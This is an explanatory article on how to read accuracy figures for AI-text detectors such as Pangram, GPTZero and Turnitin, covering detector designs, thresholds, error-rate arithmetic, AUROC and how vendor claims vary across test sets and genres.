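# How to read accuracy claims for AI-text detectors

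## What does an AI-text detector do, and how are its errors counted?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, wrote a piece of text. Dozens of detectors came onto the market after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Teachers check essays with them, publishers check manuscripts, and researchers use them to estimate how much writing in the press or on the web is now AI-generated. The best-known commercial products are Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and the AI checker from Turnitin, which also sells plagiarism-detection software to universities. Makers advertise accuracy figures such as 99 or 99.98 percent. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know what the detector computes and what counts as a mistake.

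### Two designs

Pangram and GPTZero are trained classifiers. The maker collects many texts of known origin, labels each "human" or "AI", and adjusts a neural network until its output matches the labels. The choice of texts matters a lot. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), which announced a detector the company soon withdrew, describes training on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic, so that the network can't use the topic to tell them apart. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a larger version of the same idea. They start from about 28 million human documents dated 2021 or earlier and have LLMs write "mirrors", texts that closely match the human ones in content. Mirroring every document would cost too much, and most pairs would be too easy for the network to learn anything from. So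 they run a partly trained version on the human documents, mirror the ones it wrongly flags as AI, and train again.

A network will also learn any accidental difference between the human and AI texts it is trained on. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the product of that name, shows a pair from a dataset of scientific papers in which the human text is all in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, and the AI text has normal capitals. A classifier trained on such pairs could score very well using capitals and spacing alone, so makers have to remove these cues.

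Predictability methods need no labelled examples. An LLM works by assigning a probability to every possible next word. One can run a finished text through such a model, note the probability of each word that actually came, and average the negative logarithms. The result is the text's log-perplexity:

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(word *i*, given all the words before it)

Here L is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every token had a probability of one half, the log-perplexity would be 0.69, and if every token had a probability of one tenth, it would be 2.30. LLM output tends to have a low log-perplexity because a model generates text by picking high-probability tokens, while people write less predictably.

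A detector never receives the prompt, which can make machine-written text look less predictable than it was. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Given that request, the answer is quite predictable. Without it, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" in one sentence look very improbable, and the paragraph's perplexity is well above the average for human writing. Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this by using a second, closely related model. It divides the text's log-perplexity by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how improbable one model's next-word predictions are under the other. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low when a machine wrote the text.

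Predictability methods have become less reliable. Emi and Spero note that perplexity-based detectors misclassify human texts that are in LLMs' training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. The models used to measure predictability also go out of date. In 2024 Binoculars caught over 90 percent of ChatGPT samples while flagging 0.01 percent of human texts. When Adam and colleagues ran it on output from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, with a 1 percent allowance for false alarms, it caught between 0 and 42 percent, depending on the genre. GPTZero caught 97 percent or more. GPTZero was testing its own product on texts it had made, but the bias would have to be very large to produce a gap that wide.

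Trained classifiers do worse on writing unlike their training data. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five networks and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one (1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance). All five reached at least 0.994 on texts from the same source as the training data, compared with about 0.91 for perplexity methods. All five did worse on texts from another source. These were small academic models trained on tens of thousands of texts, while a commercial detector with millions has been trained on far more kinds of writing.

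### From score to label

Hans and colleagues ran the capybara paragraph through three detectors, which shows how a text gets its label. Binoculars gave it a score of 0.73. With this method, scores below the threshold of 0.901 indicate machine text, so the paragraph was correctly labeled "AI". DetectGPT, an earlier predictability method, gave it 0.14. There, scores above the threshold of 0.17 indicate machine text, so the label was "human". The version of GPTZero available at the time gave it a 49.71 percent score for AI. Each detector has its own scale, so a score means little without its threshold.

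A score near 50 percent is also ambiguous, as Adam and colleagues explain, because it can mean either that half the text is certainly AI-generated or that there is an even chance all of it is. GPTZero now gives separate probabilities for human, AI and mixed. The version of Pangram used in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) split a text into segments, gave each a probability, and then produced an overall score and a label. Pangram 4, the 2026 version, returns the fractions of a text that it rates as AI-written, AI-assisted and human. To turn those fractions into a verdict, *IdeaLens* (2026) follows Pangram's own rule and counts a text as AI when the AI fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction is at least 0.5. A document rated 40 percent AI and 30 percent AI-assisted scores 0.55 and counts as AI, but it would score 0.45 and not count as AI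 if only 10 percent were AI-assisted.

When a detector comes without a threshold, the usual method is to choose a false alarm rate and then find the threshold that produces it. *IdeaLens* used 80,000 human documents and set the threshold so that 1 percent of them were flagged. The false alarm rate is therefore 1 percent on those documents, but it may be different on other kinds of writing.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago study, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran detectors on 1,992 human passages and an equal number from each of several LLMs. With the threshold at 0.1, Pangram flagged 0.10 percent of the human passages (2) and missed 0.45 percent of GPT-4.1's (9). At 0.5, it flagged no human passages and missed 26 of GPT-4.1's. Raising the threshold to 0.9 had no benefit on this corpus, since there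 were no false flags left to remove, and it increased the misses to 32.

Changing the threshold often affects a detector's error rates less than one would expect. In the same study, GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.71 percent at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, presumably because nearly all its scores were at the ends of the scale. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports the same clustering for Pangram, with scores mostly at 0 for human text and at 1 for AI text. When such a detector misclassifies a text, the score is often so close to the wrong end of the scale that no reasonable threshold would correct the error.

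### Counting the errors

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector. An LLM wrote 200 of them and students wrote 800. The numbers are invented.

| | Detector says AI | Detector says human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM wrote it | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| A student wrote it | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures come from this table.

| Measure | What it counts | Calculation | Result |
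|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | AI texts among all texts | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| False positive rate | Flagged texts among the human texts | 8 / 800 | 1% |
| False negative rate | Missed texts among the AI texts | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Detection rate | Caught texts among the AI texts | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Accuracy | Correct labels among all texts | (180 + 792) / 1,000 | 97.2% |
| Precision | AI texts among the flagged texts | 180 / 188 | 95.7% |

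Research papers often call the detection rate "recall", "sensitivity" or "true positive rate".

A false positive rate of 1 percent means that the detector flags 1 in 100 human essays. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 8 of 188, or 4.3 percent. The share of wrong flags would change with the prevalence of AI-written essays, even if the detector stayed the same.

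Now suppose the university lowers the threshold, and the detector catches 196 of the 200 AI essays but flags 40 human ones. The detection rate rises to 98 percent and the false positive rate to 5 percent. Accuracy falls only from 97.2 to 95.6 percent, even though the number of students falsely flagged rises from 8 to 40.

Any one of these figures can look excellent for a useless tool. Emily (2026) points out in *Pangram is not an oracle*, a post in the newsletter *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, that a system that always answers "synthetic" has no false negatives, and one that always answers "authentic" has no false positives. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, found a real example when they gave 54 documents to a detector named Content at Scale. It got all 18 human documents right but caught none of the 36 written by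 ChatGPT, so its false positive rate was zero and its accuracy was 33 percent. If the test had included 90 human documents instead of 18, the same behaviour would have given an accuracy of 71 percent.

Many tools give answers such as "possibly AI" or "mixed", so their measured accuracy also depends on how those answers are scored. Weber-Wulff and colleagues scored the same results three ways. Turnitin's accuracy was 76 percent when only firm, correct answers counted, 79 percent when a half-right answer earned half a point, and 81 percent on a finer scale.

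AUROC is sometimes called accuracy too. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, a summary of the Jabarian and Imas study for general readers, puts Pangram's "accuracy" at 100 percent for most models and types of writing, but that figure is based on AUROC. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks AI texts above human ones without using a threshold, so it can differ greatly from accuracy at a particular threshold. On passages by Claude Opus 4, for example, Originality.ai had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every genre but missed 37 percent of the passages at a threshold of 0.5, because many of them scored higher than the human texts but still below 0.5.

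### Why a verdict is an inference

A plagiarism checker searches a database for passages that match an essay, and both the teacher and the student can compare any match with the essay. An LLM composes new text, so there is usually no original to find, and a detector can judge only the style. Weber-Wulff and colleagues note that text-matching software also makes mistakes but can supply evidence, while a detector returns a sentence such as "This document was likely written by AI", which nobody can check. A student accused on that basis alone has no specific evidence to dispute.

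Hans and colleagues say their score predicts how likely it is that a similar language model *could* have generated the text, not whether one did. OpenAI gave the extreme example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is identical whoever writes it. Ordinary prose shows much more of a writer's habits, but short or formulaic passages show less, and OpenAI called its own classifier very unreliable below 1,000 characters.

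Some detectors now highlight the sentences that most affected the score. GPTZero's version, Deep Scan, can help a user understand the score, but it only breaks the same inference down by sentence and adds no outside evidence of who wrote the text. Better evidence would have to come from something other than style, such as drafts, an edit history, or a watermark or log that the AI provider creates when the model generates the text. Watermarks and logs require the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

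The inference can still be a good one. Its reliability depends on the detector and the texts, and has changed a great deal since 2023.

### The detectors of 2023 and their successors

OpenAI released its free detector on 31 January 2023. On the company's own "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26 percent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human texts. On a corpus split evenly between the two, those rates give 58.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

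Between March and May 2023, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors, including OpenAI's and Turnitin's. They and one collaborator wrote or generated the 54 test documents, so they knew the origin of each. Averaged over three scoring rules, no tool reached 80 percent accuracy and only five reached 70. Averaged over the tools as well, accuracy was 96 percent on human writing in English, 74 percent on unedited ChatGPT output, 42 percent on ChatGPT output lightly edited by a person, and 26 percent on ChatGPT output reworded by a paraphrasing program. GPTZero flagged all or part of 3 of the 9 documents that people had written in English, and 6 of the 9 that people had written in other languages and then machine-translated. The researchers concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable".

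That verdict was fair for the tools of spring 2023, and people still quote it, but it does not apply to the commercial detectors of 2025 and 2026, which do far better. Jabarian and Imas call the earlier independent tests out of date, and their own results support this. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero flagged 0.71 percent of human passages, Originality.ai 0.11 percent and Pangram none. Pangram and GPTZero each missed under 3 percent of the passages from each of the four main LLMs in the study. The free, open-source detector in the same test, built on output from the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged 95 percent of the human passages, so the improvement does not extend to all detectors.

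Later checks had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram each labelled 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent LLMs without error. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a much larger sample of human writing, and Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. However, Pangram 4 caught only 71 percent of the texts in a benchmark of AI writing in languages other than English.

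## What does a figure such as 99.98 percent accuracy measure?

An accuracy of 99.98 percent means two wrong labels in every 10,000 texts. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether the detector labeled two human texts as AI or two AI texts as human. The number also depends on how many of the texts came from an AI and which labels the tester counted as wrong. Pangram has advertised 99.98 percent accuracy since at least December 2025, and its other published data show how much these choices matter.

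### Where the figure comes from

Pangram (2025) promised users "the same accuracy as always" when it announced version 3.0 of its detector, and put that accuracy at 99.98 percent "in detecting AI-generated text". It did not state the test corpus, the share of AI texts in it, or the threshold.

The figure could be ordinary accuracy, measured over human and AI texts together, or a detection rate, measured over AI texts alone, which Pangram often calls "accuracy". Emi's *Does Pangram detect Llama 4* reported an accuracy of 99.93 percent, or 7,334 texts out of 7,339. Meta's Llama 4 models wrote all of those texts, so a program that labels everything "AI" would have scored 100 percent. In September 2026 Pangram's home page, *AI Detector*, listed "99.8% accuracy" for Claude Opus 5 and 99.6 percent for GPT 5.6, which were also detection rates.

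An older, more detailed claim appears in *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* (Emi and Spero, 2024), which reported 99.85 percent accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.19 percent on almost 2,000 documents. That accuracy corresponds to about three wrong labels, and one more would have lowered it to about 99.8 percent. The later figure of 99.98 percent must come from a different, larger test, because one error in 2,000 documents gives 99.95 percent and none gives 100 percent.

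Pangram's website has also carried several figures at once. In *Pangram 4*, Utomo (2026) reports that in August 2026 the home page had 99.98 percent at the top and "99.9%+" in a badge below it, while the FAQ had "over 99%". The FAQ also gave a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, while the documentation for the newest version gave 1 in 24,000. Utomo, who works for eesel, which sells an AI blog-writing service and runs its drafts through Pangram, treats the figures as different measurements "presented with the same confidence". That seems fair.

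By September, a badge reading "3rd-Party Verified" had appeared next to the "99.9%+" badge. The outside tests Pangram cites include the University of Chicago study by Jabarian and Imas. For GPT-4.1, that study's counts give an accuracy of 99.35 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 99.72 percent at a threshold of 0.1. These results are excellent, but they don't verify the 99.9 percent figure.

When Pangram 3.0 came out, the technology news site The Decoder reported an accuracy of 99.98 percent and a rate of one misclassified human text in 15,000. These are two different results. An accuracy of 99.98 percent means one error in 5,000 texts. The 1 in 15,000 comes from a separate table that covers only human essays.

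### Which labels count as errors

Pangram 3.0 had four labels, and its announcement shows how often human-written essays received each one. The last column adds each row's rate to the rates in the rows below it.

| Label given to a human essay | Share of essays | Error rate if this label and those below it count as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fully human-written | 99.84% | (correct) |
| Lightly AI-assisted | 0.14% | 0.16%, or 1 in 625 |
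| Moderately AI-assisted | 0.013% | 0.0194%, or about 1 in 5,200 |
| Fully AI-generated | 0.0064% | 0.0064%, or about 1 in 15,600 |

People wrote all of these essays, so every label except "fully human-written" is a mistake. Pangram's 1 in 15,000 counts only the worst mistake. If a course bans AI altogether, a student whose essay is labeled "lightly AI-assisted" is also in trouble. The rate that matters to that student is 1 in 625, about 25 times as high.

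The free version had a different error rate again. Pangram turned off the assistance labels there by default, so lightly assisted text appeared as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated. A free user would therefore have seen about 1 in 5,200 human essays labelled as AI, three times the advertised rate.

Choosing which labels count as errors amounts to choosing a threshold. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) gives the score range for each of that version's labels: up to 0.25 is human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately assisted, and 0.75 or more AI. Counting only the AI label as a flag sets the threshold at 0.75, and counting the two assisted labels as well lowers it to 0.25.

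The top two rows of the table add up to 99.98 percent, the same as the headline figure. This may be a coincidence, since Pangram doesn't connect the two, and "as always" suggests that the headline figure is older than the table. If the figure did come from those rows, it would cover only human essays, not AI text.

Pangram didn't give the number of essays either, but it may have used the set of 62,971 English academic texts listed in the model cards for Pangram 3.1 and 3.3. (A model card is a document in which a developer describes what a model does, how it performed in tests and where it fails.) Mistakes on 88, 8 and 4 of those texts would produce exactly the three published rates. Other totals would also fit, but if Pangram used this set, the advertised rate of 1 in 15,000 is based on mistakes on just four essays.

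Pangram 4, released on 29 July 2026, uses a different rule for whole documents. According to Utomo, it labels a document human if it rates at least 90 percent of the characters as human, AI if it rates at least 80 percent as AI-generated, and "Mixed" otherwise. Pangram counts a Mixed label as an error when it tests the detector on purely human or purely AI texts. This is stricter than the count behind the 1 in 15,000 figure, which left out human essays labelled as partly AI. A document that Pangram 4 rates as 40 percent AI and 30 percent AI-assisted counts as AI in *IdeaLens*, but Pangram's own document label would be Mixed.

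### How the share of AI texts changes accuracy

Pangram 4 is a better case for studying accuracy because the company has published both error rates. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041 percent and a false negative rate of 0.3396 percent. According to the counts in the model card, which Utomo reproduces, Pangram 4 wrongly flagged 41 of 1,000,000 human texts from FineWeb, a collection of English web pages, and missed 1,766 of 519,993 English texts written by 26 AI models.

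Accuracy combines the two rates, and the weights depend on the share of AI texts in the test:

accuracy = 1 − (AI share × false negative rate) − (human share × false positive rate)

If half the texts are human-written and half are AI-generated, accuracy is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3396%) − (0.5 × 0.0041%), or 99.83 percent. The next table uses the same two error rates for 100,000 texts with different mixes.

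| Share of AI texts | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 3 | 99.99% |
| 5% | 4 | 17 | 99.98% |
| 20% | 3 | 68 | 99.93% |
| 50% | 2 | 170 | 99.83% |
| 80% | 1 | 272 | 99.73% |

Pangram 4 reaches 99.98 percent accuracy when about 5 percent of the texts are AI-generated. Its accuracy falls as the share of AI texts grows, even though its decision about any given text stays the same, because it is about 80 times as likely to miss an AI text as to flag a human one.

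The same calculation can be used to work out the share of AI texts in a sample from the published accuracy and error rates. On a random sample of 66,855 texts from RAID, a public benchmark, Masrour and colleagues report 99.26 percent accuracy for Pangram 3.3, with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent and a false negative rate of 0.93 percent. These figures imply that roughly 80 percent of the sample was AI text. On an even mix, the accuracy would have been 99.53 percent. The same card lists "100%" accuracy on 91 essays by non-native English writers. That set contained no AI texts, so the figure means only that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the essays.

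Press reports can confuse error rates with accuracy. The headline of The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) gives a rate of one mistake per 24,000 documents, but that rate applies only to human documents. Pangram 4 made one mistake per 294 AI documents, and it would make about one per 580 on an even mix of the two. The article itself gives the rates for both human and AI documents.

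### AUROC, and why the published figure doesn't fit

Glickenhaus and colleagues also report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.9916. To draw the curve, a tester starts with a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing, then lowers it gradually, plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at each step.

The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the share of human–AI pairs in which the AI text has the higher score. Suppose two human texts score 0.1 and 0.4, and three AI texts score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The AI text has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, the exception being the AI text at 0.3 and the human text at 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. The share of AI texts in the corpus doesn't affect this number, which is an advantage over accuracy.

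Pangram 4's error rates set a minimum for its AUROC, provided that all three figures come from the same corpus and the same score. A random AI text scores above the threshold with probability 0.996604, and a random human text scores below it with probability 0.999959. When both happen, the AI text has the higher score. The probability of both is 0.996604 × 0.999959, or about 0.9966, so the AUROC must be at least that high even if the detector ranks every other pair wrongly.

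The published 0.9916 implies that Pangram 4 put 0.84 percent of pairs in the wrong order, but the two error rates allow at most 0.34 percent. Yet the abstract gives all three numbers in one sentence, as if they described one result.

One possible explanation is that the AUROC comes from a different and harder set of texts. The two error rates come from two separate collections. Kharisma (2026), who works at eesel, lists the AUROC test set in *Pangram 4 review* only as "Pangram's own corpus".

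The other possibility is that Pangram computed the AUROC and the error rates from different outputs. According to Utomo, Pangram 4 works through a document in overlapping windows of 512 tokens, estimates for each token whether it is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and then looks for the most likely sequence of labels across the whole document. It takes the document label from that sequence and calculates its AI-involvement score separately. If the AUROC came from this score and the error rates from the labels, the minimum of 0.9966 would not apply, even on identical texts. Neither explanation implies that Pangram did anything wrong, but in both cases the AUROC and the error rates describe different things, so neither can be used to check the other.

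### What Pangram 3 missed

Pangram also ran its previous version, 3.3.2, on the 519,993 AI texts it used to test Pangram 4. Pangram 3.3.2 missed about 10,370 of them, a false negative rate of 1.9942 percent. Pangram 4 missed 1,766, a rate of 0.3396 percent.

This is a large improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the old headline. If "99.98% accuracy in detecting AI-generated text" was a detection rate, Pangram 3 should have missed about 104 of those texts, but it missed a hundred times as many.

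The headline figure of 99.98 percent is too high for these texts even if it means ordinary accuracy. The Decoder reports that Pangram 4 has 14 times fewer false positives than Pangram 3, which puts Pangram 3's false positive rate at about 0.057 percent. Pangram 3 was therefore right on about 99.94 percent of human texts and 98.01 percent of AI texts. Accuracy is a weighted average of those two numbers, so it can't exceed 99.94 percent, whatever the mix of human and AI texts.

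The comparison is a little unfair to Pangram, because the 99.98 percent figure dates from 2025 or earlier, and several of the 26 AI models in the July 2026 test did not exist then. In May 2026 Pangram told its users that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models "has been incorrectly flagged as human", and it released version 3.3 to reduce those misses. The figure may therefore have been correct for an older set of texts. But Pangram 3.3.2, released after that fix, still missed 2 percent, and the home page still showed 99.98 percent in August.

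The home page's figures for individual AI models have a similar problem. In September it listed 99.5 percent accuracy on Google's Gemini 3, from a test in November 2025. Kharisma reports that when Pangram retested the Gemini family with version 3.3.2 for the new model card, the miss rate was 5.138 percent. Pangram 4 lowered it to 0.498 percent.

A detector's miss rate depends on the text it is tested on, even when the version stays the same. Masrour and colleagues report false negative rates for Pangram 3.3 of 0.00 percent on academic writing, 0.23 percent on creative writing, 0.93 percent on the RAID sample and 1.50 percent on a random sample from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. An advertiser could subtract any of these rates from 100 and truthfully publish the result as the share of AI text detected.

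The rates for Pangram 4 will vary in the same way. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested its successor, Pangram 4.1, in November 2026. The detector had a false positive rate of 0.00 percent, which agrees with Pangram's own result, and caught 96.7 percent of documents in which both the ideas and the prose came from an AI. The miss rate of 3.3 percent is about ten times the company's figure for Pangram 4, and would mean an accuracy of roughly 98.4 percent on an even mix of human and AI documents.

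### What other companies claim

Pangram's competitors advertise similar-looking numbers that measure different things. Kharisma collected their claims in August 2026, and Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* lists false positive rates for some of the same companies.

| Company | Advertised figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99% | Accuracy |
| GPTZero | 1% | False positive rate |
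| Turnitin | Under 1% | False positive rate, only for reports of more than 20% AI text |
| Copyleaks | 99% | Accuracy, from the company's own tests in English |
| Copyleaks | 0.2% | False positive rate |
| Originality.ai | 0.5% or 1.5%, depending on the model | False positive rate |
| Winston AI | 99.98% | Accuracy, with no false positive rate |

Winston AI and Pangram advertise the same accuracy figure, the highest among these companies. But a student can't use Winston AI's figure to judge the risk of a false accusation. Turnitin doesn't advertise an accuracy figure. It advertises a rate for mistaking human writing for AI writing, the error that matters most to students. That rate excludes some mistakes, such as a report that 15 percent of a student's own essay is AI-written.

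A detector's miss rate, the share of AI texts it fails to flag, can be calculated from its accuracy and false positive rate only if both come from the same test and the proportion of AI texts in that test is known. If Copyleaks had measured its 99 percent accuracy and 0.2 percent false positive rate on one corpus with equal numbers of human and AI texts, it would have missed 1.8 percent of the AI texts. The same assumption gives GPTZero a miss rate of 1 percent. Copyleaks also publishes accuracy by language, and the lowest figure is 93.08 percent.

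Pangram describes GPTZero's claimed false positive rate of 1 percent as "250x worse than Pangram", which implies a rate of 0.004 percent for Pangram, or 1 in 25,000. But Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told critics on the forum Hacker News that its rate on public datasets was "roughly around 1 in 10,000", as Utomo notes. By that figure, GPTZero's claimed rate would be 100 times as high as Pangram's, rather than 250.

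Pangram also ran GPTZero on some of its own test documents and measured a false positive rate of 2.01 percent, twice what GPTZero claims. The University of Chicago researchers measured 0.71 percent, below the claim. The choice of human texts could easily account for this difference, and Pangram chose its own.

Pangram criticizes Copyleaks' 0.2 percent figure, saying that "a naked number in isolation like this does not tell the whole story", because nobody outside Copyleaks knows where the data came from. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to Pangram's 99.98 percent.

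### Reporting only one kind of error

In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender calls it "disingenuous" that Pangram's website presents case studies with only one of the two error rates, since a detector can avoid one kind of error entirely by giving every text the same label.

Her first example is a test on Gemini 3.8 Flash that included no human texts. Pangram 4 labelled 998 of 1,000 texts as fully AI-generated and two as human, and the company called this an accuracy of 99.80 percent. In her other example, Pangram 4 flagged none of 25,996 human-written essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a corpus of student essays. That test included no AI texts.

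Her objection is right about each page on its own. Someone who reads only the Gemini page can't rule out that Pangram 4 flags nearly everything. But both pages describe Pangram 4, and a detector that flags nearly everything could not have left all 25,996 essays unflagged. If Pangram used the same version and the same rule for its labels in both tests, the results together show that it makes few errors of either kind on texts like these.

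Bender finds the zero suspicious as well. She writes that perfect results usually point to a fault in the evaluation, such as test texts that were also in the training data. The zero is less surprising than it sounds, because at Pangram 4's published false positive rate of 0.0041 percent, 25,996 human essays should produce about one false flag on average, with roughly a one in three chance of none. The possibility that Pangram trained on the test essays is harder to dismiss. Masrour and colleagues themselves warn against trusting external benchmarks as a current measure once they are public, since developers can "trivially" train on them.

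Pangram's model cards address much of the complaint about one-sided reporting. The company began publishing them in February 2026, after it made the 99.98 percent claim. The card for version 3.3 gives false positive rates for twelve sets of human writing and false negative rates for three sets of AI writing, with the number of texts in each. The Pangram 4 card adds false negative rates for each AI model and for 18 languages. Kharisma compared six companies and found that only Pangram published both error rates with sample sizes.

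The 3.3 card defines four labels but doesn't specify which of them count as false positives, and for Pangram 3.0 that choice changed the error rate by a factor of 25. According to the card, some of the company's tests use new texts from the same datasets that supplied the training data, while others use sources absent from that data. The tables don't mark which kind of test each row reports. The false positive rate of 0.02 percent on English academic writing could therefore describe essays much like those Pangram trained on, or essays from an entirely new source.

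## What texts was the detector tested on, and were there enough of them?

In Pangram's own tests, version 3.3 flagged about 1 in 200 human-written poems and none of 9,989 movie scripts. An advertised error rate is an average over the texts the tester collected, so the same detector would have had a different rate on a different collection. The number of texts also matters, because a small test will usually miss an error that happens once in 10,000 texts.

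### Error rates by type of writing

The table compares the false positive rates that Pangram published in March 2025 with those that Masrour and colleagues gave for version 3.3 in May 2026. The last column is an estimate from the 2026 rate and sample size. The 2025 list had no sample sizes.

| Type of writing | March 2025 | May 2026 | Texts in 2026 test | Flagged in 2026 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
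| News | 0.001% | 0.03% | 100,199 | 30 |
| Academic writing | 0.004% | 0.02% | 62,971 | 13 |
| Poetry | 0.05% | 0.49% | 12,769 | 63 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.000% | 0.01% | 65,053 | 7 |
| How-to articles | 0.07% | 0.04% | 166,194 | 66 |
| Recipes | 0.23% | 0.02% | 22,421 | 4 |
| Movie scripts | 0.0% | 0.00% | 9,989 | 0 |

Pangram said in 2025 that its detector works best on texts longer than a couple of hundred words, written in complete sentences and with plenty of original input from the writer. Recipes and poems are often short and fragmentary, and they are rarer online, so the detector was trained on fewer of them. News and scientific abstracts are formulaic, but the company had enough training text of those kinds to compensate.

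Formatting can also cause errors. Pangram converts capitals and spacing to a standard form before scoring, so those can't affect the result, but the company warns that bullet points, tables of contents and equations still raise the risk of a false flag. Masrour and colleagues advise users to remove headers and footers, and to submit plain text rather than a PDF. Kharisma quotes one anecdote that fits Pangram's warning, from a Hacker News commenter whose text passed as human after they deleted the bullets from three bullet points and left the words unchanged.

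Error rates also differ by language. In the 2025 list, the false positive rate on Wikipedia articles was 0.016 percent in English, 0.02 percent in Japanese, 0.07 percent in Spanish and 0.08 percent in Arabic. One possible cause is a shortage of training text. Pangram once found that a bug in its word counting had left East Asian languages underrepresented in the training set.

Pangram 4's bigger problem in other languages is missing AI text. Kharisma reports the company's miss rates as 0.34 percent in English, 1.24 percent across 18 languages and 5.32 percent in Urdu. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 missed 29 percent of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark. It still did much better than an open detector, which missed 64 percent of the same texts. The gap between 1.24 and 29 percent must come from the choice of texts or from how each tester counted the labels.

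An overall average hides differences between types of writing. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which ran Pangram 3.3 on whole books, gives the detector's false positive rate as 0.04 percent, weighted by sample size. Averaging the rows of the 3.3 model card in the same way gives the same figure. How-to articles make up 35 percent of the texts in that average, and long-form creative writing, which is closer to most books, makes up 2 percent. Poems are under 3 percent of the texts but account for a third of the false positives. Leaving them out would lower the average to 0.03 percent, while giving every type of writing equal weight would raise it to 0.07 percent.

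A longer passage gives a detector more evidence, but a very long document also gives it more chances to make a mistake. The book study counts a book as free of AI text only if Pangram flags none of the windows it divides the text into. If each window had an independent 0.04 percent chance of a false flag, a human-written book of 100 windows would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one. To limit the effect of such errors, the study reserves its "substantial" category for books in which Pangram flags more than a quarter of the windows.

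### Why did the news and poetry rates rise?

Between March 2025 and May 2026, Pangram's published false positive rate rose about 30-fold on news, 10-fold on poetry and 5-fold on academic writing. It fell by more than 90 percent on recipes. The detector changed in that time, and the texts and the labels that count as errors may have changed too.

The news texts, at least, probably changed, since the 2026 row is multilingual and the 2025 row names no language. Pangram also introduced its "AI-assisted" categories with version 3.0, after the first table. The 2026 rates would be higher, even for an equally good detector, if they count those labels as errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) similarly found that Pangram's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT was much higher when "mixed" labels counted as AI.

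The model card for Pangram 3.1 makes the comparison even harder because the company published two sets of results, one on its German site in February 2026 and the other on its English site in May. Both list the same model name, release date and sample sizes.

| Type of writing | 3.1, February copy | 3.1, May copy | 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 0.52% | 3.50% | 0.49% |
| How-to articles | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.04% |
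| News | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Academic writing | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Neither copy gives a reason for the difference. A stricter labeling rule, an unannounced update to the model, or a correction to the data could explain it.

Whether version 3.3 was an improvement also depends on which copy it is compared with. When Pangram announced version 3.3, it credited a lower overall false positive rate to progress in "challenging domains like poetry". The number of flagged poems fell from about 447 in the May copy to 63, but it barely changed from the February copy's figure of about 66. The announcement also mentions a slight rise in false flags on human text that had gone through Google Translate, yet the cards for 3.1 and 3.3 both show one false flag in 600 texts (0.17 percent).

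Pangram hasn't published enough to determine what caused the increase since 2025. A change in the detector, the texts or the labels could explain it alone, and all three may have contributed.

### The detector that learned Wikipedia's formatting

A large test set can be misleading if it comes from the same source as the training data. Pangram reported this problem with one of its early models, when the company first added Wikipedia articles to the training set.

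Pangram tests for false positives on several kinds of text collection. Its "holdout" sets each contain 10,000 to 10 million texts that the company takes from large public databases and keeps out of training. Its "VIP" sets each contain about 1,000 texts that staff collect by hand and read. The early Wikipedia model did very well on the holdout set but very badly on the hand-collected articles.

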